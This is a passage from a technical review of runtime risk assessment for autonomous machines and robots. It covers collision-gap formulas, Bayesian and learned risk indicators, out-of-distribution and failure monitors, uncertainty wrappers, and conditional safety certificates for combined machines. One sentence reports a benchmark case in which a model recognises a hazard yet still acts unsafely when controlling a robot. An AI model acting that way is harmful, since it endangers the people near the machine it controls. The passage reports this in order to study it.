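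Distance rules allow for worse behaviour. The best known, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, sets a minimum gap between a vehicle and whatever is in front of it:

minimum gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the vehicle's speed, ρ its response time, a the maximum acceleration it might have before responding, and b the braking it can certainly achieve. The vehicle in front has speed u and maximum braking B. For a person standing still, u is zero. At 1.5 metres per second, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the warehouse vehicle needs a gap of about 1.8 metres. This is slightly more than its ordinary stopping distance of 1.6 metres because the rule allows for the vehicle speeding up before it responds. If an oily floor halves the braking, the required gap grows to 3.2 metres, so no fixed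 value of b suits both floors.

Schneider and colleagues consider such physics-based rules insufficient for judging risk as people do, because the rules do not account for how road users influence each other. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down before a child appears. Neither formula can capture the risk at that point, because there is no gap to measure yet.

### SINADRA and the use of background knowledge

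Reich and Trapp (2020) try to add this kind of knowledge in *SINADRA*. At design time, engineers build a Bayesian network that links visible clues to what people are likely to do, and the vehicle uses it during operation to estimate risk. The inputs are features such as road layout, weather, lighting, traffic rules and the behaviour of others. The output is a risk class for each of the vehicle's candidate actions.

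In the warehouse, a hand truck parked at the end of a shelf could be such a clue. Suppose somebody is working behind the shelf in 5% of cases. When somebody is there, a hand truck stands outside 60% of the time, and when nobody is there, 5% of the time. If the vehicle sees a hand truck, the probability that somebody is behind the shelf rises to

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 39%

If one in five people behind a shelf steps out as the vehicle passes, the presence of a hand truck raises the probability of an encounter from 1% to almost 8%, so the vehicle can slow down before anyone is visible. Without a hand truck, the probability falls to about 0.4%, which may justify passing a little faster.

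*Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Reich, Wellstein and colleagues, 2021) presents open-source software that implements the idea. The program classifies the situation and then uses the Bayesian network to predict others' intentions. It converts those intentions into a range of possible paths and calculates the risk from them. A demonstration in CARLA estimates the risk from a vehicle in front that might brake. The demonstration shows that the steps work together, which is a much weaker result than a comparison with collisions such as the one for ReSonAte. Schneider and colleagues report a later application to a distributed logistics system.

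An engineer can inspect a Bayesian network and question every number in it, which is difficult with a neural network. But the numbers can still be wrong, or become wrong when the warehouse changes. If each picker gets a second hand truck and the spares stay in the aisles, a hand truck is no longer a reliable sign that a picker is there, and the vehicle slows down unnecessarily. It would be worse if pickers started leaving their hand trucks at the door, because the vehicle would then mistake an occupied aisle for an empty one.

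### What LADRI learns

Engineers can let a model learn the links between clues and risk from examples instead of specifying them. Patel and Liggesmeyer (2024) propose this for automated cars in *LADRI*, and Patel tests it in detail on simulated motorway driving in *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*.

The software converts sensor data into eight features. Three concern time, including time-to-collision, and three concern distance, including the minimum gap from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The other two are the braking needed to avoid a crash and the car's kinetic energy. A learned model uses these features to predict severity and controllability, two ratings that car makers already use in design-time hazard analysis. Severity runs from S0 to S3, and controllability runs from C0, where a crash is easy to avoid, to C3, where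 it is very hard to avoid.

Patel trained four types of model on one simulated route. After tuning, the two best models, both built from many decision trees, predicted severity and controllability correctly in about 99.9% of cases. The neural network was correct in 91% of cases for severity and 87% for controllability. In further simulations with sudden acceleration, emergency braking and cars changing lanes, a tree-based model mostly tracked the correct ratings. However, it was late to predict C3 when a warning would matter most, as the car in front braked hard at 27 metres per second.

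The 99.9% is weak evidence about accidents, however, because Patel assigned the "correct" ratings using a table of thresholds for time-to-collision, minimum gap and required braking, not crash or injury data. The models received the same three quantities as inputs, so they learned to reproduce the table, which a few lines of ordinary code could do without error. Consistent with this, Patel's analysis of feature importance found that severity depended mainly on the two features that define it in the table, and controllability on the two that define controllability.

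The table is also a questionable measure of harm because it assigns the highest severity, S3, whenever the time-to-collision is under 5 seconds. A car moving at 1 metre per second towards a queue 4 metres away would get S3, although a collision at that speed would do very little damage. To show that learning adds something, researchers would have to train or test such a model on actual outcomes, as Hartsell and colleagues did with simulated collisions.

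### Scoring danger beside a robot arm

Katranis and colleagues avoid training altogether. Their method for people working beside robot arms converts three measurements into scores between 0 and 1 with fixed formulas. The distance score is 1 at the minimum safe distance and falls exponentially to 0 at the limit of the robot's reach. The speed score rises with the square of the speed and also takes into account whether the arm is moving towards the person. The head score is 0 when the worker faces the robot's hand and approaches 1 as they turn away. The total is a weighted average:

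total = (distance score + speed score + 2 × head score) / 4

The head counts double because it is the only one of the three measurements that describes the person's behaviour.

The researchers applied the formulas to two recordings of a robot handing an object to a worker. One showed a normal handover and the other a dangerous one, in which the worker was distracted and stood close to the arm for longer. The robot moved the same way both times, and the speed score peaked at about 0.55 in each. The head score stayed near 0 in the normal handover and near 1 in the dangerous one. The method separated two cases that a speed limit could not distinguish, but two recordings are too few to show how often it would raise a false alarm or miss a danger.

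Averaging the scores can hide a danger, and the total is not a probability. An attentive worker at the minimum safe distance from an arm with a speed score of 0.55 gets a total of (1 + 0.55 + 0)/4, or 0.39. A worker near the edge of the robot's reach who is looking out of the window while the arm moves slowly might score 0.1 for distance, 0.1 for speed and 1 for the head, which gives a total of 0.55. The formula therefore ranks the second situation as more dangerous, but many safety engineers would disagree. Katranis and colleagues advise looking at the individual scores before deciding.

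An advantage of fixed rules is that engineers can prove how the software will apply them. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor for human-robot work with a computer-checked proof, written in the proof language Lean, that the program follows its rules. The monitor takes in distance, speed and contact force, and outputs a risk level and a matching action. The case study runs it on seven example states, from a robot working alone to an emergency. Engineers still have to establish whether a given distance is really dangerous, because the proof does not cover that.

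### Hazards that are missing from the model

All these methods calculate only the risks that somebody has built into them. The bow-tie diagram for people in the warehouse vehicle's path doesn't include forklift trucks, so the software would still report 0.00002 collisions an hour if one were about to hit the vehicle from behind as it braked for a cardboard figure. None of LADRI's eight features registers a vehicle behind the test car either. When another car cuts in during the motorway tests and the test car brakes abruptly, Patel remarks that it is fortunate no vehicle is following.

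This objection is strong against any claim that runtime assessment finds unknown hazards by itself, but weaker against the more limited claim that the methods track known hazards better than a fixed estimate can. An unlisted cause can also show up indirectly. If new lamps cause the camera model to make errors, a monitor for unfamiliar images may flag the change, and ReSonAte would then raise the model's failure probability even though lamps aren't a listed cause. But this helps only when the cause affects a listed barrier and looks unusual. The monitor would miss a cardboard figure because it looks like a person, and the forklift because it is behind the camera.

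Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used language models to extend the list of hazards. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that analysis based on a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" or "lift" fails when robots accept open-ended instructions, because each new instruction can create a new combination of risks. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) has a language model analyse every command before the robot acts. The model receives the command, a description of the surroundings, the robot's abilities and facts about the user, such as their age group. It then fills in a twelve-cell grid covering four types of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential) at three levels (task, environment and user). If someone told the warehouse vehicle to leave a pallet by door four, such a check might identify door four as the fire exit,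 which measurements of distance or speed would not reveal.

Language models can recognise hazards that nobody programmed in. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o found 18 of 19 hazards placed in a scene, including an unsecured gas cylinder and a blocked safety shower. It missed a cylinder hidden behind another object and raised four false alarms, two of them about things that weren't there. This is still useful to a person making a list of hazards, who can delete four wrong entries in a minute.

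Attempts to judge danger from moment to moment have been much less successful. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta et al., 2026) tested whether three small open models that process both images and text could classify 34,912 moments in recordings from mobile robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best reached 73% accuracy, but a program that always answered "safe" would have reached 72%. No configuration recognised more than about 1% of the unsafe moments.

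The models did better at warning in advance. Some configurations gave a warning before 84 of the 86 unsafe events, but most of these warnings came too early to be useful. The best configuration for timing gave only 19 warnings that left enough time to brake and came no more than 5 seconds earlier than necessary. The test also did not involve unknown hazards. The team defined unsafe moments mainly by distance, which a laser scanner measures far more reliably.

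Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, offers an explanation for such false alarms. Zhou showed two small models 355 pairs of construction scenes that differed only in whether a worker stood near an excavator or far from it. The models wrongly called 74% and 100% of the distant scenes hazardous. Yet Zhou could read the worker's position from their internal activity with fair accuracy, so the models had encoded the distance but largely based their answers on the worker and excavator appearing together. When Zhou made one model's answer depend on its own internal estimate of the distance, the share of safe scenes it cleared rose from 36% to 58%, and it detected real hazards as well as before. A warehouse vehicle with that error rate would still stop for a large share of the people it could safely pass.

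Larger models may judge distances better, but recognising a danger and avoiding it are separate abilities. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of 91 hazardous household scenes and 12 safe ones, includes an example in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognises a risk but still acts unsafely when controlling a robot.

An engineer would also have to quantify a newly found hazard before the software could include it in the collision rate. If a language model identified the forklift as a hazard, the engineer would have to estimate how often one follows closely, how often the vehicle brakes unnecessarily, and how reliably the forklift driver reacts. Grimmeisen and colleagues plan to automate part of this work. A language model would suggest ways the robot could fail, and a second program would inject faults into a simulation to find which sequences of events lead to those failures.

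## Estimating how far the AI component can be trusted at the moment

ReSonAte's collision formula uses the probability that the camera model fails in the current state. Tests before sale give an average failure probability over many conditions, which may be far too low for the current image. Engineers estimate the current value in three main ways. Out-of-distribution detection measures how much an input differs from the training data. Uncertainty wrappers attach an error probability to each output according to conditions such as rain or blur. CUBICS, a method from August 2026, counts how often the model succeeds and fails in each kind of situation.

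Any such probability has to refer to a particular failure, and *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) bases its definition of uncertainty on this point. For the warehouse vehicle, overlooking a person and reporting one who isn't there are separate failures with separate probabilities. The probability of overlooking a person is harder to estimate because a detector gives confidence scores only to the objects it reports. Its output for an aisle with an undetected worker therefore looks the same as its output for an empty aisle.

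### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Image models can become much less accurate when images differ from those they were trained on. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on one setting from NICO++, a collection of 230,000 photographs sorted by surroundings. The classifier was right 94% of the time on new images from that setting and about 25% of the time on images from others, such as water or rock. On wildlife camera pictures, accuracy fell from 91% to 31% when the camera location changed.

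An out-of-distribution detector calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The simplest kind uses the model's own output. A classifier divides 100% among the possible classes, and a low share for the top class suggests an unfamiliar input. Another kind stores the list of numbers that the network computes internally for each training image, and measures the distance from the new image's list to the nearest stored one. A third trains a separate model to estimate how probable the new image is, given the training data. The designer usually sets the threshold on ordinary images, for example so that 5% of them cause a false alarm.

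Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tried six detectors on five data sets. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unfamiliar inputs that raise an alarm and the share of familiar ones that don't. Guessing scores 0.5. The best detector for each data set scored between 0.61 and 0.90, but no detector was best on all five. The one that estimates an image's probability scored 0.89 on office objects photographed with different cameras but only 0.52 on NICO++, where the detector that uses the classifier's top share did best, at 0.90. A designer who doesn't know what kind of change to expect therefore can't be sure of choosing the right detector.

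A model can also be confidently wrong. On Office-Home, which contains photographs, drawings and product pictures of everyday objects, the classifier's accuracy fell from 40% on familiar images to between 11% and 30% on unfamiliar ones. Its top share barely reflected this drop and scored only 0.52 as a detector.

### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking mistakes

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can flag images that the camera model handles correctly and miss images that it gets wrong. If the warehouse buys bright blue pallets, every image may look unfamiliar, although the people in it are as easy to detect as before. An image of a worker half hidden behind a shelf may resemble thousands of training images, and the camera model may still miss the worker.

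Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested monitors for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the 10,777 people in 2,693 ordinary photographs. The researchers then added monitors that reject images in which the detector appears to have missed someone. They set each monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate and measured the share of people YOLOv8 had found in the remaining images. They repeated the test with the same thresholds on six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather.

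| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of six unusual kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Best of three out-of-distribution detectors | 65.5% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Monitor trained on the detector's misses | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the out-of-distribution detectors were barely better than chance. Given one image with a missed person and one without, they would correctly identify the image with the missed person 52% to 54% of the time, compared with 93% for the monitor trained on misses.

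This monitor compares two descriptions of the same image, one from inside YOLOv8 and one from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. A smaller network learns to turn each description into a list of 64 numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. Training on images labelled "everyone found" or "someone missed" makes the two directions similar in the first case and different in the second. The monitor raises an alarm when the angle between them is wide.

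Learning from actual mistakes clearly helps, but the remaining error is large. In the accepted ordinary photographs, the detector still missed 15.5% of people. In the unusual images it missed about two thirds, although the paper's conclusion also gives a detection rate of 85% for "novel visual domains". Cartoons matter little to a warehouse, but the monitor also helped little in bad weather, where it reduced misses only from 34% to 29%. One reason to expect fewer misses in a warehouse is that the study counts missing a tiny figure in the background the same as missing a person close to the camera.

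### From alarms to accuracy and cost

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues don't treat an alarm as proof of an error. They use recent alarms to estimate what share p of the inputs is unfamiliar, and combine it with accuracies measured beforehand:

expected accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on familiar inputs + p × accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

Simply counting alarms would give the wrong p, because the detector misses some unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on familiar ones. The correction is

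p = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar images, has a 10% false-alarm rate, and raises an alarm on 26% of recent images. Then p, the share of recent images that are unfamiliar, is (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 20%. If the AI component's accuracy is 94% on familiar images and 25% on unfamiliar ones, as on NICO++, its expected accuracy is about 80%, compared with the designer's test figure of 94%.

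A weak detector makes the correction unstable. If it catches 61% of unfamiliar images and has a 39% false-alarm rate, the denominator is only 0.22, so an error of 2 percentage points in the alarm rate becomes an error of 9 points in p. A short record gives an estimate that reacts quickly but is noisy, while a long one averages over conditions that may already have passed. Either way, the estimate describes a recent period rather than the current image.

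To test the method, the team mixed familiar and unfamiliar images in known proportions and compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy. Typical errors were 1 to 10 percentage points. When unfamiliar images were rare, the estimate was usually no better than the ordinary test accuracy. When they were common, the estimate's error was often ten times smaller than that of the test accuracy. The images mostly arrived in batches that were entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar, and mixed batches gave much larger errors.

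Errors of that size are acceptable for deciding whether an image classifier still works. But the warehouse vehicle's camera model was assumed to fail in 1% of encounters, so an error of even 1 percentage point could double the calculated collision rate or reduce it to zero.

The fifth data set consists of 1,323 images from colonoscopies, in which a model marks polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Here the team assigned each outcome a cost based loosely on American medical prices. A correct result costs $635, the price of the examination. A missed polyp adds $6,100 in later costs, for a total of $6,735. If the detector raises an alarm, a clinician examines the image and the total is $1,955, or $50 less if the model would have been wrong, because the image is then useful for training.

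The team set the highest tolerable risk at $1,925 per patient, roughly the cost of calling a clinician every time. Without a detector, the expected cost reaches that limit when the model is wrong in about 21% of cases, since 635 + 0.21 × 6,100 is about 1,920. In the experiment, the cost reached the limit when about 40% of the images were unfamiliar. With the detector and the clinician, the system stayed below the limit until about 90% of the images were unfamiliar. By the same calculation, improving the detector would save more than improving the model by the same amount.

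But the version without a clinician badly underestimated the cost when most images were unfamiliar. The formula uses a single accuracy for all unfamiliar images, while the model's accuracy on images from three other sources ranged from 33% to 74%. If engineers measured an accuracy of 74% but the model was only 33% accurate on images from the hospital's new equipment, they would expect a cost of about $2,200 per patient when the true cost would be about $4,700.

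### Attaching an error probability to each output

An uncertainty wrapper bases its estimate on the conditions under which the image was taken rather than on how familiar the image is overall. Kläs and Sembach, at Fraunhofer IESE, introduced the idea in 2019. The wrapper is a separate program around the learned model and doesn't need access to its inner workings. It accounts for three sources of error: the limits of the model, poor input quality, and use outside the operating limits.

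In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) built an uncertainty estimator for a pedestrian detector in the CARLA driving simulator. They recorded whether the detector found each pedestrian at up to 25 metres, along with conditions such as distance, rain, fog and the position of the sun. A decision tree then sorted 1.2 million cases into groups with similar error rates. One group might contain pedestrians 10 to 15 metres away in light rain.

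The next step is to calibrate the estimates, which means that about 5% of the cases with a stated error probability of 5% should turn out to be wrong. Gerber and colleagues used about 400,000 fresh cases, with weather drawn from ten years of German observations, to calculate a 99.99% confidence upper limit on each group's error rate. During use, the software reads the conditions from sensors, finds the matching group and reports that group's limit.

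The limit depends on how many calibration cases a group has. If a group has n independent cases and no errors, the limit at 99.9% confidence is ln(1000)/n, or about 6.9/n, by the same reasoning that gave 3/n at 95% confidence. With 200 cases, the wrapper can't report a limit below about 3.5%, however good the model is. To report 0.1%, it would need about 6,900 cases without an error.

The limit can then serve as the camera model's failure probability in the collision formula. If it is 0.7% in clear conditions and 8% with a dirty lens, the dirt raises the calculated collision rate about elevenfold. Schneider and colleagues write that a system can respond to such an increase by rating its own sensing ability as lower or by rating the situation as riskier, but they warn that the two overlap. A designer who does both may count the same dirty lens twice.

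Some conditions are difficult to measure during operation. The simulator provides the distance to every pedestrian, but a real vehicle can't measure the distance to someone it hasn't detected. It can still calculate the probability of missing a person standing 10 metres away, which the collision formula requires.

A single group can also include cases with very different error rates. If clothing isn't among the recorded conditions, a 4% limit for light rain may combine 2% for people in bright jackets with 20% for people in dark ones. The estimate can also jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, because the two cases fall into different groups. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives, but all of them understated the error rate far more than the plain decision tree did, so the jumps are probably the lesser problem for a safety calculation.

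Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project with the engineering firm IAV that also tried the method outside research data, by adding a wrapper to an existing AI component.

### Errors that persist across camera frames

Successive camera images of the same person can share a cause of failure, as barriers in the same dust can, so their error probabilities can't simply be multiplied. For example, a steamed-up lens or a worker's dark clothing can cause errors in one frame after another.

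*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of a model that reads German traffic signs. The test data were series of images recorded as a car approached a sign, with rain, darkness, dirt and other defects added. The model misread 7.89% of single images. Taking the most common answer so far reduced the error rate to 3.69% by the tenth image. Multiplying ten error probabilities of 7.89%, which treats the errors as independent, would have given about one in 100 billion.

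Their solution gives the wrapper information about the whole series, including how many earlier answers agree with the current one and how certain those answers were. The decision tree can then learn from data how much another frame adds. For 65.9% of cases, the new wrapper could report an error probability of 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence. This was less than half the lowest value the single-image wrapper could report, and it applied to almost twice as many cases.

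The new wrapper's estimates showed no measurable overconfidence on the test images. But the calibration images came from only 392 original series, each of which the team altered in 28 ways. Versions of the same sign are not independent cases, so the real confidence is probably below 99.9%. The study also left out the check for use outside the operating limits, because all its images fell within them.

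Combining frames also makes the estimate more suitable for a collision formula, because the formula counts encounters and a person may be in view for dozens of frames during one encounter. Missing them in a single frame does no harm if the vehicle detects them in the next and still has room to stop.

### Counting successes and failures by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose updating the estimates with records from use. Engineers first divide the operating limits into situations, such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk". The model can then run in shadow mode, which means that it processes real inputs without controlling the machine. For each situation, the software counts the successes r and the failures s. It estimates the success rate with Laplace's rule, as ReSonAte does for failures, and adds a measure of how little evidence there is:

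uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

This number lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the situation is uncertain, the software splits the evidence according to the probability of each possibility. With an 80% probability of fog and 20% of clear air, a missed person adds 0.8 failures to the fog count and 0.2 to the clear-air count. The software then weights the situations by how often they occur to get an overall estimate.

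Herd and colleagues applied this to YOLOv12, a newer version of the same family of detectors, using 10,000 road images from the BDD100K data set. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | People | Detected | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
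| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The average hides the poor result in fog. With only 22 people, the true detection rate there could be between about 8% and 45%, but even 45% is well below the average. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, the overall estimate was again 65.3%. Its uncertainty was 21 times that of the simple average, but still only 0.0017. The breakdown by situation is more useful, because an engineer can respond to it by collecting more images in fog or keeping the vehicle out of fog.

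The evidence for the estimates' accuracy is limited. In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values but remained less certain for rare situations. For the road images, the study compares the estimates with the overall average rather than with new data, so it gives no prediction error to compare with Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' 0.01 to 0.1. CUBICS also doesn't account for severity. It counts a distant pedestrian behind a parked car the same as one directly ahead, so engineers would have to add severity themselves.

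Estimates for rare situations are sensitive to mistakes in sorting the evidence. If the software misclassified 1% of the clear daytime cases as fog, the estimated detection rate in fog would rise from 25% to 51%. By the formula above, the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate would be less accurate but appear more certain. Herd and colleagues conclude from their own tests that realistic sorting errors mostly blur the differences between situations. That is reassuring for common situations, but less so for fog, which has only 22 cases.

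Dividing situations more finely would help with hidden differences, but the number of situations grows quickly. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations, most of which would have hardly any data. The method also never discounts old evidence, so years of good results can mask a recent decline, and it has no count for conditions that nobody listed. Somebody also has to establish what counts as a failure. The warehouse vehicle's scanner can show that the camera model missed something, but not whether it was a person or a pallet.

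A system can use a record of where each model performs well to choose between them. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) simulates an unmanned aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The paper maps where each of two neural networks performs well. During use, a monitor selects the network that suits the current conditions, or a conventional fallback if neither does.

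### False alarms and availability

All these estimates depend on past frequencies, so their calibration can fail when conditions change. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms whose learned models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It set the alarm thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 5% on successful runs. On new runs, a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the arm stops making progress had false-alarm rates of 7.3% with one robot model and 7.0% with another. It missed 12% of failures with the first model and 48% with the second. A monitor that reads the first model's internal activity had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% on tasks that were new to it.

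When failures are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the camera model fails in 10 of 1,000 encounters, and a monitor catches 90% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. It will raise 9 justified alarms and about 50 false ones. Each false alarm reduces the machine's availability, the share of time it can do its job. Schneider and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates for single images are often high enough to trigger countermeasures too frequently, which is one reason to combine frames.

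Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms are worth tolerating if every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. Simplified, the limit is

acceptable false-alarm rate = failures per success × cost saved per failure / cost of a false alarm

With the first robot model, there were 0.159 failures for every success. Stopping a failed run immediately would save 0.23 resets' worth of time, while an unnecessary stop wastes about 1.24 resets' worth, including the new attempt. The limit on the false alarm rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.23/1.24, or about 2.9%, even for a monitor that catches every failure immediately. Across both robot models and different assumptions about when false alarms occur, the limit ranged from 2.0% to 3.3%.

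Real monitors catch failures late and miss some, which lowers the limit. The limit for the monitor of the arm's progress was 1.0% with the first model and 0.45% with the second, far below the actual rates of about 7%. With the first model, using the monitor raised the average cost of completing a task by 28% compared with never intervening. A timer that used no information about the robot and stopped every run after a fixed number of steps raised the cost by only about 1%. Monitoring was worthwhile in some tests with a deliberately weakened model, which failed more often.

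These limits don't carry over directly to machines that can injure people, because every failure in the study was a task that ran out of time, and the calculation doesn't account for harm. A warehouse should accept many unnecessary stops to prevent one serious collision, but there is still a limit to how many it can accept. If a vehicle makes 200 trips a day, stops without reason on 7% of them and needs five minutes to restart each time, it loses 70 minutes of work a day.

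## Reassessing risk when machines are recombined

When the warehouse vehicle docks at a conveyor, a worker's arm can get trapped between the two machines. Neither machine has this hazard on its own, so it may be missing from both makers' risk assessments. An integrator can assess the combination before the warehouse opens, but would have to do so again whenever the operator adds a conveyor or buys another maker's vehicle.

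Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, a German research institute for industrial automation, reports that factories hardly use technology that rearranges production lines automatically, because every change requires a new safety assessment. Experts do these assessments by hand, and the cost often cancels out the time saved. According to *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025), practitioners criticise risk assessments as time-consuming, and the usual standards lack guidelines for intelligent and collaborative robots. Robot makers also depend more than before on ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, replaces six paragraphs of its own guidance with a single requirement to follow ISO 12100.

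Researchers have tried to speed up reassessment in two ways. Manufacturers can state in advance what each machine guarantees, so that software only has to check whether the guarantees fit together. Alternatively, software can search a description of the combined system for hazards and compare those hazards with the available safeguards.

### Conditional safety certificates for a tractor and baler

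A round baler picks up rows of cut hay and rolls them into bales. In *WAP*, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) examine a baler that controls its tractor. A scanner on the front of the tractor measures the hay ahead. When a bale reaches its set size, the tractor stops and the baler ejects the bale.

The tractor, baler and scanner may come from three different makers. When the paper first appeared in 2015, such automation worked only for fixed pairs of machines that their makers had analysed together. That approach doesn't scale, because letting farmers freely combine 20 tractors, 30 implements and 10 scanners would create 6,000 combinations with one of each. The makers would instead prepare 60 conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts.

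The baler's maker starts with a conventional hazard analysis of the whole operation. The example assumes manufacturers have agreed that the maker of the application in control is responsible for the entire combination. One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself when it should be standing still. The accident could be life-threatening, and nobody could control it. Protection against this hazard must reach level d on the agricultural version of the Performance Level scale near houses, where bystanders are fairly common, but only level c in remote fields.

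The maker then defines several guarantees and links each one to demands on the other machines. Reduced to this one hazard, the baler's certificate could look like this:

| What the baling system may do | Tractor's protection against moving by itself | Evidence needed during use |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation anywhere | Level d | None |
| Full automation away from houses | At least level c | GPS and a map confirm the location |
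| No automatic steering or starting from standstill | No demand | None |

The location check is an example of runtime evidence, which is any yes-or-no result that a machine determines during use. This evidence has to be reliable too. If the map is missing a new playground, the system will allow full automation next to it with too little protection.

Before sale, safety experts or an authorised body check the argument behind the certificate, as they would for an ordinary certificate. The maker then stores the certificate in the machine in a form that software can read.

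After the farmer couples the machines and selects the baling program, the evaluation starts with the machines that don't depend on any others, in this case the tractor and the scanner. Schneider and colleagues call these the leaves of the hierarchy. Each leaf checks its runtime evidence and reports which guarantees it can give. The baling application, at the root, compares these guarantees with its demands and determines the best guarantee it can give. In a larger combination, machines in the middle would collect guarantees from those below before reporting their own upwards.

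Suppose the tractor offers only level c. In a remote field, the baler may use full automation. In a field beside a housing estate, the location check fails, so the farmer has to steer and start the tractor. The result can also limit the combination's speed.

People still do most of the ISO 12100 procedure at design time, when they identify hazards, estimate risks and choose protective measures. The software only checks which foreseen conditions apply and whether the combined measures are sufficient. This check takes little more than "and" and "or" logic, so Schneider and colleagues expect engineers to be able to build it to the usual standard for safety software. They are much less certain about AI-based risk prediction.

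A ConSert covers only part of what its inventors propose, a digital dependability identity for each component. This would be a machine-readable safety case that includes the component's hazard analyses, failure models and the evidence for its guarantees. The maker would keep it up to date for the component's whole life and could hide confidential details from other companies. A central registry would let a tractor maker check a new model against balers already in use.

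In 2015, Schneider and colleagues wrote that ConSerts lacked the maturity needed for this. By 2024, Fraunhofer IESE had worked on ConSerts for more than ten years, but Schneider and colleagues still illustrated the method with the baler example rather than field results. The example shows how the check works, but not how often real machines would pass it or how much performance farmers would gain.

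### SQUADfps and its three hazards

With ConSerts, the maker of the leading machine has to anticipate the joint operation. That suits farming, where every baler does roughly the same job, but a factory that makes one-off products may need a new sequence of machines for each order. Koo, Rothbauer and colleagues at Bosch and Siemens (2021) propose a shared data model for this case in *SQUADfps*. The model describes the steps needed to make a product, the machines available, the tasks people do beside them, and each machine's hazards and safety functions.

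For each task, the software retrieves the stored hazards and estimates the risk of each from three ratings: how often people do the task, how severe the injury would be and whether they could avoid it. A standard decision diagram converts these ratings into a required Performance Level. The software then looks for a safety function that covers that type of hazard and compares the function's Performance Level with the required one.

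The case study is a small production cell in which a robot arm assembles rollers from parts on a conveyor belt. The first version has only a light curtain, which detects anyone reaching through its beams. The second has a different arm with a sensor skin that switches the robot off when somebody comes too close.

| Hazard | Required level | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm shears a worker who is loading parts | e | Light curtain, level d: insufficient | Sensor skin, level e: sufficient |
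| The belt squeezes a worker who is loading parts | b | Light curtain, level d: sufficient | Light curtain, level d: sufficient |
| The arm bruises a worker who is maintaining its gripper | c | No safeguard: insufficient | Sensor skin, level e: sufficient |

Koo and colleagues also rate the bruise as less severe with the second arm, which lowers the required level to a, but it would have passed at level c as well.

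SQUADfps therefore automates more of the ISO 12100 loop than ConSerts do. The software looks up hazards, estimates their risk and evaluates whether the safeguards are sufficient. People still enter the ratings and decide how to reduce a risk, for example by buying the second arm, and a safety engineer gives final approval. A person could check three hazards in a few minutes, so the software would be useful mainly for plants with hundreds of hazards and frequent changes. The case study doesn't test it at that scale.

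The lookup also works only for hazards someone has entered. If the model lists the hazards of the vehicle and the conveyor separately, it has no entry for an arm trapped between them. Until someone adds one for docking, the software will report that every listed hazard is covered. Koo and colleagues also assume that the equipment is installed as intended, so the assessment does not cover a conveyor bolted too close to a wall.

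### AutoS² in a model factory

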